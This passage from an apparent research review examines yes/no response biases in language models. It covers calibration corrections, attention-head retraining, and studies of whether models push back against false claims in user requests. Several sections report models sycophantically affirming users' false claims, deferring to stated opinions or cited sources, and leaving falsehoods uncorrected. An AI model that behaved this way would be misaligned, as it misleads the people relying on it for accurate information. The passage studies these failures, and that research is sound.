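The thresholds that Dong and colleagues measured for using a tool raise the same problem, since the models had to answer "yes" to approve the tool. In that test, the evidence for using the tool runs from −3 to +3, and an unbiased model should start answering "yes" at zero. The researchers therefore added reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" approves. A preference for "no" makes a model look too cautious on the original question and too willing on the reversed one:

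original threshold = *t* + *b*

reversed threshold = *t* − *b*

Here *t* is the threshold without the word preference and *b* is the preference for "no". If a model's thresholds are +4 and −3, then *t* is +0.5 and *b* is +3.5. Four of the 16 models tested this way, the three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, had a *b* between 3 and 4 and a *t* within one unit of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were still cautious after correcting for this preference. The researchers also tested a model that returns a probability instead of text, so a word preference could not affect its answers, and it was cautious too.

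The effect of the word also depends on the language and on negation. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares pairs of questions about stories, where answering "yes" to one question supports the opposite conclusion from answering "yes" to the other. With plain questions, models were biased toward "no" in every combination of model and language. The bias averaged −0.11 on a scale where −0.5 means always answering "no", but its strength varied a lot between combinations. When the questions contained a negation, the bias changed direction in 19 of the 48 combinations. A model's result in English is therefore a poor guide to its result in German.

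Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the components of the answer most thoroughly. He gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Half of the prompts printed "yes" first, and half printed "no" first. A model that judges consistently should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

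With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first and −0.49 when "no" was printed first, on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". The average, −0.70, is its bias towards "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, reflects a bias towards whichever option came last. Sonnet 4.5 would therefore seem to disapprove of nearly everything if asked only whether it approves, but to oppose almost nothing if asked only whether it opposes.

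Huang then replaced the words with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer and which came first. Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for either verdict (+0.04), so its "no" answers did not reflect a tendency to disagree. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the yes/no questions, but with letters it preferred the affirmative verdict (+0.42), whether that meant approving or opposing. This preference also appeared with numbers and symbols.

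A preference for affirming whatever the question proposes is close to acquiescence, and a test that only reversed the yes/no question would have missed it in Luna. Huang treats it as a bias hidden beneath the balanced yes/no answers. If that is right, something must cancel the bias when Luna answers in words, such as a preference for the word "no" of about the same size. Alternatively, Luna may favour the affirmative verdict only when it answers with letters or symbols. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment also can't show whether Luna would accept false factual statements in the same way.

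## Probabilities, calibration and attempts to remove the leaning

When a model answers "no" to a true statement, it may have given "yes" a probability of 49% or of 1%. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed several of Anthropic's models a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability that the model would write each letter next. They called the probability of "(A)" P(True).

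### Reading a leaning from two probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To compare two answers, researchers usually take the logarithms of their probabilities and subtract:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" when the log-odds are above zero. If only these two answers count, log-odds of 0 correspond to a P(True) of 50%, +1 to 73% and −1 to 27%.

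The log-odds correspond to *e* + *b*, the evidence plus the leaning, in the earlier example of the four capitals. Suppose a model's evidence is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a constant leaning of −1.5 is added to both. The true statement then has log-odds of −0.5, a P(True) of 38%, and the model wrongly answers "no". The false statement has log-odds of −2.5, and the answer is still "no". The true statement still ranks above the false one, so the leaning has changed the criterion and not the sensitivity. Anyone who knew the leaning could subtract it and recover the right answers, but the model's output contains only the sum.

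Small choices in reading the probabilities can also change the verdict. "True" with a space before it and "True" without one are different tokens. If each has a probability of 30% and "False" has 40%, the verdict is "true" when the two are added but "false" when only the larger is used. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) takes the larger, while Bhatt and Ivanova add them. The 2026 paper also keeps the English answer words in every language, because translations of "true" and "false" often span several tokens and the first token's probability would cover only the beginning of the word.

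A model may also assign most of its probability to something other than the two answers. Laubrock excluded a condition from his statistical comparisons if the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

### What P(True) showed in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues made true and false statements from the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests. They paired each correct answer with one randomly chosen wrong answer, so half the statements were true. P(True) from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where the model was overconfident.

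This calibration result makes a strong overall leaning unlikely. Calibrated probabilities must average 50% when half of the statements are true, and a large offset would have moved the average well away from that. But the result pools many tasks, so offsets in opposite directions could have cancelled out. "True" was also option A in the printed format, so a preference for a letter could have hidden a preference for a verdict or been mistaken for one.

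The models did worse when they judged answers they had written themselves. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie near the boundary of what it would accept, whereas options written by people are easier to judge. Worked examples improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, as one would expect if they mostly adjusted the offset and scale of the log-odds.

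They also tested models with extra training from human feedback. These models were badly calibrated, but dividing their log-odds by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This adjustment, called changing the temperature, makes a model less confident, so that log-odds of +4 (98%) become +1.6 (83%). It doesn't change any answer from "true" to "false" or the reverse, so a model that rejects 80% of the true forms will still reject 80% of them. A developer can therefore improve calibration considerably without changing the leaning in the answers.

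### Subtracting the preference for a word

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had already tried to measure the offset. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They found that the model favoured answers common in the worked examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. Three positive examples followed by one negative example made a small version of GPT-3 answer "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Changing only the order of four examples raised its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

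The leanings mostly amounted to a shifted threshold. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 50%, but a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". A model with no preference should call this positive half the time, but with one prompt the probability of "positive" was 61.8%. They then divided the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input, which is the same as subtracting the log-odds. In that example the offset is 0.48. A review that the model calls positive with 60% probability has log-odds of 0.41, so after the correction it comes out just on the negative side. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 points. (Its name, contextual calibration, uses "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, which is different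 from matching probabilities to how often answers are right.)

An empty input can bias the model's answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks that ask whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two match, and the model leans towards answering that they fit. A true/false prompt with a question and a proposed answer could easily have the same problem. *Batch Calibration* avoids it by averaging the model's scores over a batch of real items.

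### Sixteen models on two sets of questions

Bhatt and Ivanova applied both ideas to yes/no questions, which they made from two existing sets of paired sentences. Questions from the first set test whether a thing has a property, as in "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" Questions from the second begin with a sentence of context, such as one saying that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then ask whether Chao is helping Yan. They used 2,100 questions from the first set and 2,056 from the second, with "yes" correct for half.

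The study tested 16 open models from four families: Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. Each family included two base models and a version of each trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained either the question alone or an instruction and two worked examples followed by the question. One example was answered "yes" and the other "no".

All the models in a family leaned the same way on a given dataset with a given prompt, but the direction changed between conditions. On the property questions without examples, all four families leaned to "yes". On the context questions, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned to "no". Adding examples switched MPT from "yes" to "no" on the property questions and Falcon from "yes" to "no" on the context questions. The examples reduced the leaning in every family except MPT. Models trained to follow instructions leaned less, on average, than the base models.

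Bhatt and Ivanova then tried two corrections. The context-free one measures the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the very start of a text, with no question, and subtracts them. The dataset-specific one uses real questions:

*c* = (1/2*n*) × [Σ log P(yes) − Σ log P(no)]

Here *n* is the number of questions used to estimate the correction, and the sums run over those questions. This *c* is half the average log-odds and is not the criterion of signal detection theory. The correction subtracts it from log P(yes) and adds it to log P(no) for each new question. (The paper states these signs the other way round, which would double the leaning.)

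An invented example with four questions shows the effect:

| Question | log P(yes) | log P(no) | Log-odds | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tokyo the capital of Japan? | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | −2.3 | −0.2 | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Is Kyoto the capital of Japan? | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.9 | −1.6 |

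The log-odds add up to −5.2, so *c* is −5.2/8, or −0.65, and the correction raises each log-odds by 1.3. The model now accepts Canberra and still rejects Sydney and Kyoto. The researchers estimated *c* on four fifths of the questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had covered every question.

These are the relative changes in average leaning and average accuracy. A change of −100% in the leaning removes it, and a decrease of more than 100% reverses its direction.

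| Questions and prompt | Context-free: leaning | Context-free: accuracy | Dataset-specific: leaning | Dataset-specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property, question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Context, question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Property, with examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Context, with examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The context-free correction overshot in three of the four conditions. In the worst case, the average leaning ended up slightly larger than before and in the opposite direction. These percentages come from averages over models that lean in opposite directions, so they can exaggerate a change when the original average is small. For the dataset-specific correction, the results for individual models agree with the percentages, as nearly every model ended up close to zero.

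A correction of this kind usually raises accuracy only slightly, because a leaning mainly shifts errors between true and false statements and adds relatively few. In the earlier table of invented models, removing a 30-point gap raised balanced accuracy only from 75% to 78%, a relative gain of 4%.

### What the correction can and cannot establish

The dataset-specific correction requires a sample in which half the questions are known to have the answer "yes", but it doesn't require labels for individual questions. Suppose an unbiased model's log-odds average +2 on true forms and −2 on false ones. On a balanced set, the overall average is zero and the correction changes nothing. With three false forms for each true one, the average is −1, so the correction would add 1 to every log-odds value and make the model accept more false statements.

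Easy distractors cause the same problem in a balanced set. If the false forms average −4, the overall average is again −1, although the model has no preference for "no". The correction then moves the threshold to the midpoint between the averages for true and false statements, which removes the leaning and usually raises accuracy. Both results show that the threshold was in the wrong place for those statements, so the model's answers did not use all the information in its scores. They do not show that the original imbalance came from the answer words.

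In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) repeated the work with 12 newer models from the Falcon, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The models leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no questions when the prompt included worked examples. The corrected method subtracts the average log-probability of each answer, estimated on a balanced sample, and 100 questions were enough for stable results. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B for the base version and the one trained to follow instructions.

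| Questions | Base, before | Base, after | Instruction version, before | Instruction version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.6% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 59.0% | 87.9% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Properties | 79.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Context | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |

On the short stories, the base model scored 28 points lower than the instruction version, but the correction reduced the difference to less than one point. Before the correction, the base model gave the same answer 91% of the time. A model with that split can score at most 59% on a balanced set, which is what the base model scored, so all its errors came from giving that answer when it was wrong. This is the clearest case in which a leaning hid knowledge. The instruction version gained little from the correction because it had less of a leaning.

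In the same comparison on these stories, Zhao's correction with empty inputs gained 11.8 points, batch calibration 26.5 and the new method 28.9. On multiple-choice questions, none of the three helped much, and Zhao's method lowered the base model's score by about 10 points, as one might expect when there was little leaning to correct.

A correction estimated in one setting seldom works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a correction as successful in a new setting if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in leaning and the gain in accuracy. Corrections taken from another dataset passed in 22% of cases, and those from another model or prompt passed in 10%. The test is strict, especially where the original gain was small, but a developer still could not measure a model's preference for "no" once and subtract it everywhere.

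### Does habit explain the leaning?

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether habit can explain the human yes-bias. Language models learn from text without social pressure, so if habit were enough, they should lean consistently toward "yes". They didn't, and the researchers conclude that the human bias comes mainly from social causes.

The results count against the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which one word is more common everywhere. Such a preference would have the same direction on both datasets, and the context-free correction would have removed it. But the habit could also depend on the kind of question, and a measurement taken with no preceding text would miss that. Written text is also a poor substitute for the questions that a child hears. The experiment therefore shows that text alone does not reliably produce a yes-bias in models, but it does not show that habit plays no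 part in people.

### Training away the preference for "No"

Correcting the probabilities leaves the model unchanged. Yu and colleagues looked for the leaning inside four small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B) and tried to remove it through training. Of their five reasoning benchmarks, StrategyQA already consists of yes/no questions, and they converted the other four. Those cover questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and law-school logic (AR-LSAT).

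Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall, or the hit rate, is the share of true forms that get a "yes". On MuSiQue, Llama had a precision of 86% and a recall of 56%, so its "yes" answers were fairly reliable, but it did not answer "yes" to nearly half of the true forms. Llama was also more confident when it answered "no", whether or not that answer was right.

The pattern was different in mathematics, where Llama accepted 34% of the true GSM8K forms and about 26% of the false ones. It could hardly tell them apart and mostly guessed "no". Gemma leaned towards "yes", accepting 84% of the true forms with a precision of only 55%. A Gemma 7B model also accepted nearly everything in the arithmetic test at Iowa State.

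**Attention to the answer words.** Language models of this type contain hundreds of attention heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to the earlier words, which determine how much information it takes from each of them. The prompt told the models to answer "Yes or No", so Yu and colleagues could measure how much weight each head gave to those two words while the model processed the question:

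negative attention score = Σ (*Y* + *N*) × log(*N*/*Y*)

*Y* and *N* are the weights on "Yes" and "No", and the sum runs over the positions after the instruction. A head with weights of 0.10 and 0.30 adds 0.4 × 1.1, or 0.44, at one position. A head with weights of 0.001 and 0.003 has the same ratio between them but adds only 0.004, because both weights are so small.

Across 1,500 questions, a model's total score rose with its confidence in "no". The correlation was 0.36 for Mistral, 0.48 for Qwen, 0.53 for Llama and 0.63 for Gemma. Of the 100 attention heads with the highest scores, 74% to 80% were the same across question types.

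This overlap fits a general preference for "No", but word order could also explain it. "No" came after "Yes" in the printed instruction, so a head that favours the later of two words would score highly on every dataset. Reversing the order would distinguish between these explanations.

Retraining the attention heads tests the cause more directly. The researchers took questions from another benchmark that a model could answer as open questions, turned them into true statements, and kept the ones to which it wrongly said "no". They trained up to 30 high-scoring heads, one at a time, to produce "yes". They changed only the parts that determine where a head attends, undid any change that raised the score, and stopped early to avoid creating a yes-bias.

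If true and false forms are equally common, the true-false gap is twice the difference between recall and accuracy. This gives the approximate gaps, in points, before and after the training:

| Benchmark | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | −15 | 0 | −14 | +6 |
| MuSiQue | −33 | −15 | −47 | −23 |
| AR-LSAT | −43 | −15 | −46 | −17 |
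| GSM8K | −40 | +59 | −68 | +54 |
| MATH | −7 | +65 | −74 | +32 |

The method worked as intended on StrategyQA, where Llama's d′ stayed at about 2.3 or 2.4 while its criterion moved from roughly +0.4 to zero. On MuSiQue and the logic questions, the leaning shrank by half or more. On the mathematics questions, the training replaced a leaning to "no" with a leaning to "yes", and Llama's new leaning was larger than its original one. Llama's d′ on GSM8K was only 0.2 to 0.3 before and after training.

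Yu and colleagues count the mathematics results as improvements, partly because F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose. But a model that answers "yes" to every item in a balanced set has an F1 of 0.667. After retraining, Llama scored 0.650 on GSM8K and 0.663 on MATH, so the new leaning toward "yes" raised its F1.

Retraining kept the models' scores on three of the original, unconverted benchmarks within a point of their previous values, so it didn't damage their general ability. Training randomly chosen heads worked less well. A simpler change, adding four worked examples to the prompt without retraining, worked almost as well on arithmetic. It raised Mistral's recall on GSM8K from 16% to 76%, while retraining without examples raised it to 78%.

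### Post-training changes more than the threshold

Post-training is the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In a November 2026 study, Laubrock asked whether post-training changes what a model knows or how the model turns that knowledge into an answer. He compared six base models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. He calculated d′ from the ranking of the log-odds, so it did not depend on the threshold, and averaged over both orders of the answer words.

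He used plain statements about various facts and negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d′ for the four models that reliably answered with the two expected words. The highest possible d′ for the negated statements is 4.54.

| Model | Plain, base | Plain, post-trained | Negated, base | Negated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.79 | 1.84 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
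| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.41 | 1.68 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.94 | 1.77 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0 respectively. Removing this apparent bias toward "False" would not have helped OLMo 2 much. With a d′ of 0.80 and no leaning, it would judge about 66% of the statements correctly. Apertus had a d′ below zero, which a leaning can't cause, so removing the bias would not have helped it at all.

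Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these separated true from false negated statements perfectly in both base models, so the models did contain the information. A classifier trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones backwards, which suggests that the answers depended on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example conversations, fixed most or all of this problem.

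Post-training made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written the German texts, lowering average d′ by 0.34. The fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but a search found none to judge who had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock retrained the OLMo 2 base model with 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements on news articles. Its d′ rose to 4.28 on new articles but was −0.58 on chat messages, because the features that mark AI text in news are signs of human writing in chats. Training on labelled judgements can therefore change sensitivity as well as the threshold, and the improvement may reverse on a different kind of text.

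The criterion also moved after post-training. On hotel reviews, half of which were fake, the post-trained models answered "Truthful" 83% to 92% of the time. Post-training spread the log-odds of the authorship judgements much more widely, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on human feedback need a higher temperature.

### Confidence in "yes" and confidence in "no"

The calibration of P(True) can't be meaningfully compared between true and false forms, because splitting the statements by the correct answer makes every uncertain model look miscalibrated in both halves. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a P(True) of 70% to 100 statements, of which 70 are true. The model seems underconfident on the 70 true forms alone, because all of them are true, and badly overconfident on the other 30, because none of them are.

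A researcher can instead separate the model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers and compare its confidence in each group with how often it was right. Results from Yu and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. On GSM8K, Llama's "yes" answers were right 59% of the time and its "no" answers about 53%. On the logic questions, the figures were 55% and 51%. Yet the model was more confident in its "no" answers on both benchmarks, so it was more overconfident when it answered "no". These results come from one small model from 2024.

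Most calibration results pool the "true" and "false" answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups statements with similar probabilities and averages the difference between the stated probability and the share answered correctly. Yu and colleagues report that retraining lowered Mistral's error on all five benchmarks, for example from 0.353 to 0.260 on MATH. The gap on MATH also went from −74 to +32 points, which the calibration error does not show.

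More recent work uses the same measure. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has models check answers to school science questions, and reports an error of 0.32 to 0.34 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, depending on the prompt. That is poor calibration, but the figure doesn't show which verdict the model rated as too likely. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores P(True) for calibration and for ranking on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Such data would let researchers split the results by answer within each language.

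### Models that return only text

All of these corrections need the probabilities of the answer words, but many leading models run on their developers' servers and return only text. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest prompting such a model with the same question many times and counting the answers, though they expect this to be less precise. If a model outputs "no" all 100 times, its probability of "yes" could be 3% or one in a million. The dataset-specific correction averages log-odds, and these two probabilities differ by more than 10 on that scale.

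A model can also state its confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason, give an answer and then write the probability that the answer is correct. A "no" with a stated confidence of 80% converts to a P(True) of 20%, and statements can be ranked by this value. But the model writes the number after its verdict, so whatever pushed it towards "no" may also affect the number.

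Reasoning makes the probabilities harder to interpret, even when they are available. Laubrock left the space for reasoning empty so that the next word would be the answer, and *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* turned reasoning off for its main Qwen3 models, so their probabilities describe answers given without reasoning. If a model first reasons its way to a verdict, the next word will usually repeat that verdict, and the probability of "true" will be close to 0 or 1. To learn how close the decision was, a researcher would have to run the reasoning many times for each statement and count how often it ended in "true".

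## Whether the leaning appears in realistic requests

In most of the tests so far, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. In ordinary use, people often mention a false belief while asking for something else, such as help with an exam. A model that correctly answers "false" to "The capital of Japan is Beijing" on a test might not correct the same claim when a student asks what to read about it. Researchers have to put the same statement into both kinds of prompt to find out whether this happens.

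### The same falsehood in a test and in a request

*Pushback in a Haystack* does this with 35,120 true and false statements in five languages, made from 1,756 MMLU items. To limit the cost, the researchers ran seven models on a sample of 179 items, which gave 895 true and 2,685 false statements. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

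In one prompt, the user asks whether the statement is true. In another, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or resources related to the statement. In a third, a professor asks for academic papers. Some requests also include a source for the statement, such as a friend, a textbook or the professor's own research.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked the phrases in each reply that rejected or affirmed the statement. A rejection could be explicit ("is false") or indirect ("highly controversial"), and an affirmation could be praise or confirmation. Its labels agreed fairly well with native speakers' labels, but indirect rejections were the hardest to identify.

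Models generally pushed back less against a false statement in a request than in a direct question. This drop was smallest for the two Qwen 3.5 models. All seven models responded differently depending on who was asking and where the statement came from, and they pushed back less against a claim from a textbook than one from a friend.

Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to requests contained some pushback. Both pushback and some affirmation of the falsehood appeared in 29.4% of the replies, or about 45% of those with pushback. When both appeared, the affirmation usually came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1% of its replies.

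A reply without pushback did not necessarily accept the claim, because it could list some textbooks without addressing whether the statement was true. A fact that contradicted the statement also did not count as pushback if the reply didn't comment on the statement itself. For example, if a student wrote that sunspots peak every hundred years and the reply recommended reading about "the 11-year solar cycle", that phrase alone would not count. The 65.3% may therefore understate how often the replies contained the right information.

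The models could have made some of the corrections they missed. When the researchers made replies begin with "Wait a minute", pushback increased, and for some models in English it matched the rate for direct questions. Some of these gains came with more pushback against true statements, which would be expected if the phrase partly made the models less willing to accept any claim. The Qwen models wrote "wait" unprompted in over 95% of their reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

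### How people read the replies

The researchers also tested whether pushback changed people's minds. They recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese, and had them rate the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Each person saw one kind of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

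Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers judged the false statement inaccurate in just 46.7% of their final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. After indirect pushback, both figures were below 29%. The replies to requests averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback, so it was easy to miss.

Chinese speakers changed their ratings reliably only after affirmation followed by indirect pushback. This odd result may come from the particular statements and replies, which differed between languages. Only about 25 people per language saw each kind of reply. The study also included no true statements, so a lower rating could mean that a reader had understood the correction or had become more doubtful in general.

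### How strongly the user assumes the claim

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) varied how firmly the user assumed a claim was true. It put each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five prompts, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. A judge model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral.

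The table shows accuracy averaged over all five prompts. The first column of figures is the true-false gap, in points, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Gap, little or no reasoning | True claims, reasoning | False claims, reasoning | Gap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +19 | 75.1% | 58.1% | +17 |
| Qwen3 8B | +22 | 69.8% | 67.2% | +3 |
| Qwen3 32B | +20 | 77.3% | 66.3% | +11 |
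| GPT-5 mini | +11 | 74.1% | 68.3% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1 | 82.8% | 73.2% | +10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19 | 86.2% | 73.7% | +13 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, but all six models still did better on true claims. The gaps alone are weak evidence of a leaning, because most of the claims came from a game in which players tried to write deceptive ones. Neutral replies to true or false claims also counted as errors.

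Comparing the prompts gives better evidence because the claims stayed the same. As the user's assumption grew stronger, models agreed more often with both true and false claims, which is consistent with a lower threshold for agreement. With the strongest wording, reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims. However, in the two strongest prompts the user asks for writing that supports the claim, so some of that agreement may come from following instructions.

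A much smaller experiment compared different ways of introducing a falsehood. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a small model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, on 25 facts. They wrote five Italian prompts for each fact, all containing the same falsehood:

| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Errors out of 25 |
|---|---|
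| Presupposed it | 18 |
| Said that most people agree with it | 4 |
| Attributed it to an invented source | 3 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 |

The question "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" presupposes a falsehood. The model made far more errors on prompts like this than on any other kind, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises.

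The experiment does not show that presupposition alone caused the errors, because most of the presupposed prompts also ask a different question from the other four versions, although Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical across all five. The presupposed London prompt asks for a population, while the other versions end by asking for the capital, which invites a correction. Six of the 25 presupposed prompts ask for the disputed fact itself, as in "Who wrote Manzoni's *Divine Comedy*?" (Dante wrote it). Separate results for those six would help show how much the change of question mattered.

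Ignorance doesn't explain all the errors either. The researchers found signs of the correct answer in the model's internal activity for 25 of its 29 errors across the five kinds of prompt. Suppressing the internal signal for the false name corrected 11 of those 25 answers, while suppressing a random signal corrected none.

### Confirming a belief the user has just stated

Models can also make the opposite mistake of correcting a claim when the user wants something else. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (August 2026), Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The user has just stated the belief, so the right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. The questions covered 500 true and 500 false claims and 18 ways of expressing a belief.

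The table gives the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the ten models. The top row combines "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model that its job was not to check facts.

| Expression | True claims | False claims | True claims, no checking | False claims, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe and similar | 86.2% | 48.3% | 94.5% | 80.7% |
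| Vaguely remember | 83.2% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 79.0% | 57.0% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 54.4% | 69.1% | 78.1% | 80.6% |

A general tendency to avoid "yes" can't explain these results. It would also lower the share of "yes" answers for true claims, but with "believe" and similar verbs the models answered "yes" to 86% of those. The difference also remained when the researchers changed the position of "yes" among the options.

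The bottom row shows more clearly what went wrong. A model that checks facts will treat "Do I seriously doubt that X?" as asking whether the doubt is justified, so it should answer "yes" more often when X is false, as the models did. In a sample of written reasoning, 43% of the responses checked the claim. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for responses that didn't check it.

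Varying the instructions provides causal evidence that fact-checking contributes to the errors. For "believe" and similar verbs, requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 37.2%, and forbidding it raised accuracy to 80.7%. All the instructions included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief, so the reminder alone can't account for the improvement. Allowing fact-checking without requiring it raised accuracy only to 56.8%.

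This failure is almost the reverse of sycophancy. A model that agreed with everything a user said would get a perfect score here but would never correct a falsehood in a request for study resources. Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B took part in both studies, and both kept most of their pushback in realistic requests, but the 9B model confirmed only 35% of false beliefs while the 27B model confirmed 85%. A model's readiness to correct a claim therefore doesn't settle whether it can recognise when nobody has asked for a correction, though the two studies used different prompts and settings.

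### Measuring a test leaning and sycophancy separately

A test leaning shows up when nobody has expressed an opinion, whereas sycophancy is an inappropriate change in a model's answers when a user does. For false statements, researchers can measure the change as

change = *F*(user asserts it) − *F*(neutral question)

where *F* is the share of false statements that the model accepts. Consider two invented models:

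| Model | Accepts false forms on a test | Accepts them from a user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The test makes B look more agreeable than A, although only A gives way to users. The two models seem much the same if we look only at what they accept from users. So the models that Braun reported as leaning towards "no" on legal questions might not contradict a user who stated a false claim.

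A model can show almost no leaning toward "yes" or "no" on a test and still react strongly to a user's opinion. In Huang's moral dilemmas, GPT-5.6-Luna answered "yes" and "no" about equally often. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* tested the same model on everyday choices, such as whether to name a puppy Cooper or Biscuit. Compared with a neutral question, its agreement rate was 28 points lower when the user wrote "Cooper is the better choice, right?" and 48 points higher when the user had "settled on" Cooper.

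The comparison with a neutral question removes a constant preference for "yes" or "no", but agreement still can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which strongly favoured "no" in Huang's experiment, agreed with only 1% of the neutral questions about these choices. Adding "right?" could hardly lower that further, so the small change of −1 point doesn't show that the model was indifferent to the wording. These choices have no correct answers, so the results measure agreement rather than acceptance of falsehoods.

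Experiments on models' internal workings also suggest that agreement with a user is partly separate from factual judgement. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) disabled a small set of attention heads that carried the user's opinion, which greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. However, a model's leaning towards "true" or "false" can change while its overall accuracy stays the same, so the experiment would need separate scores for true and false statements to show that the leaning on the test had not changed.

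Deferring to a user differs from deferring to a source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models the same wrong answers, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed expertise. Attributing them to the source changed 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. In AuthorityBench, by contrast, made-up citations led some models to reject claims more often. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the internal signal associated with the source reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the signal associated with the user reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42.

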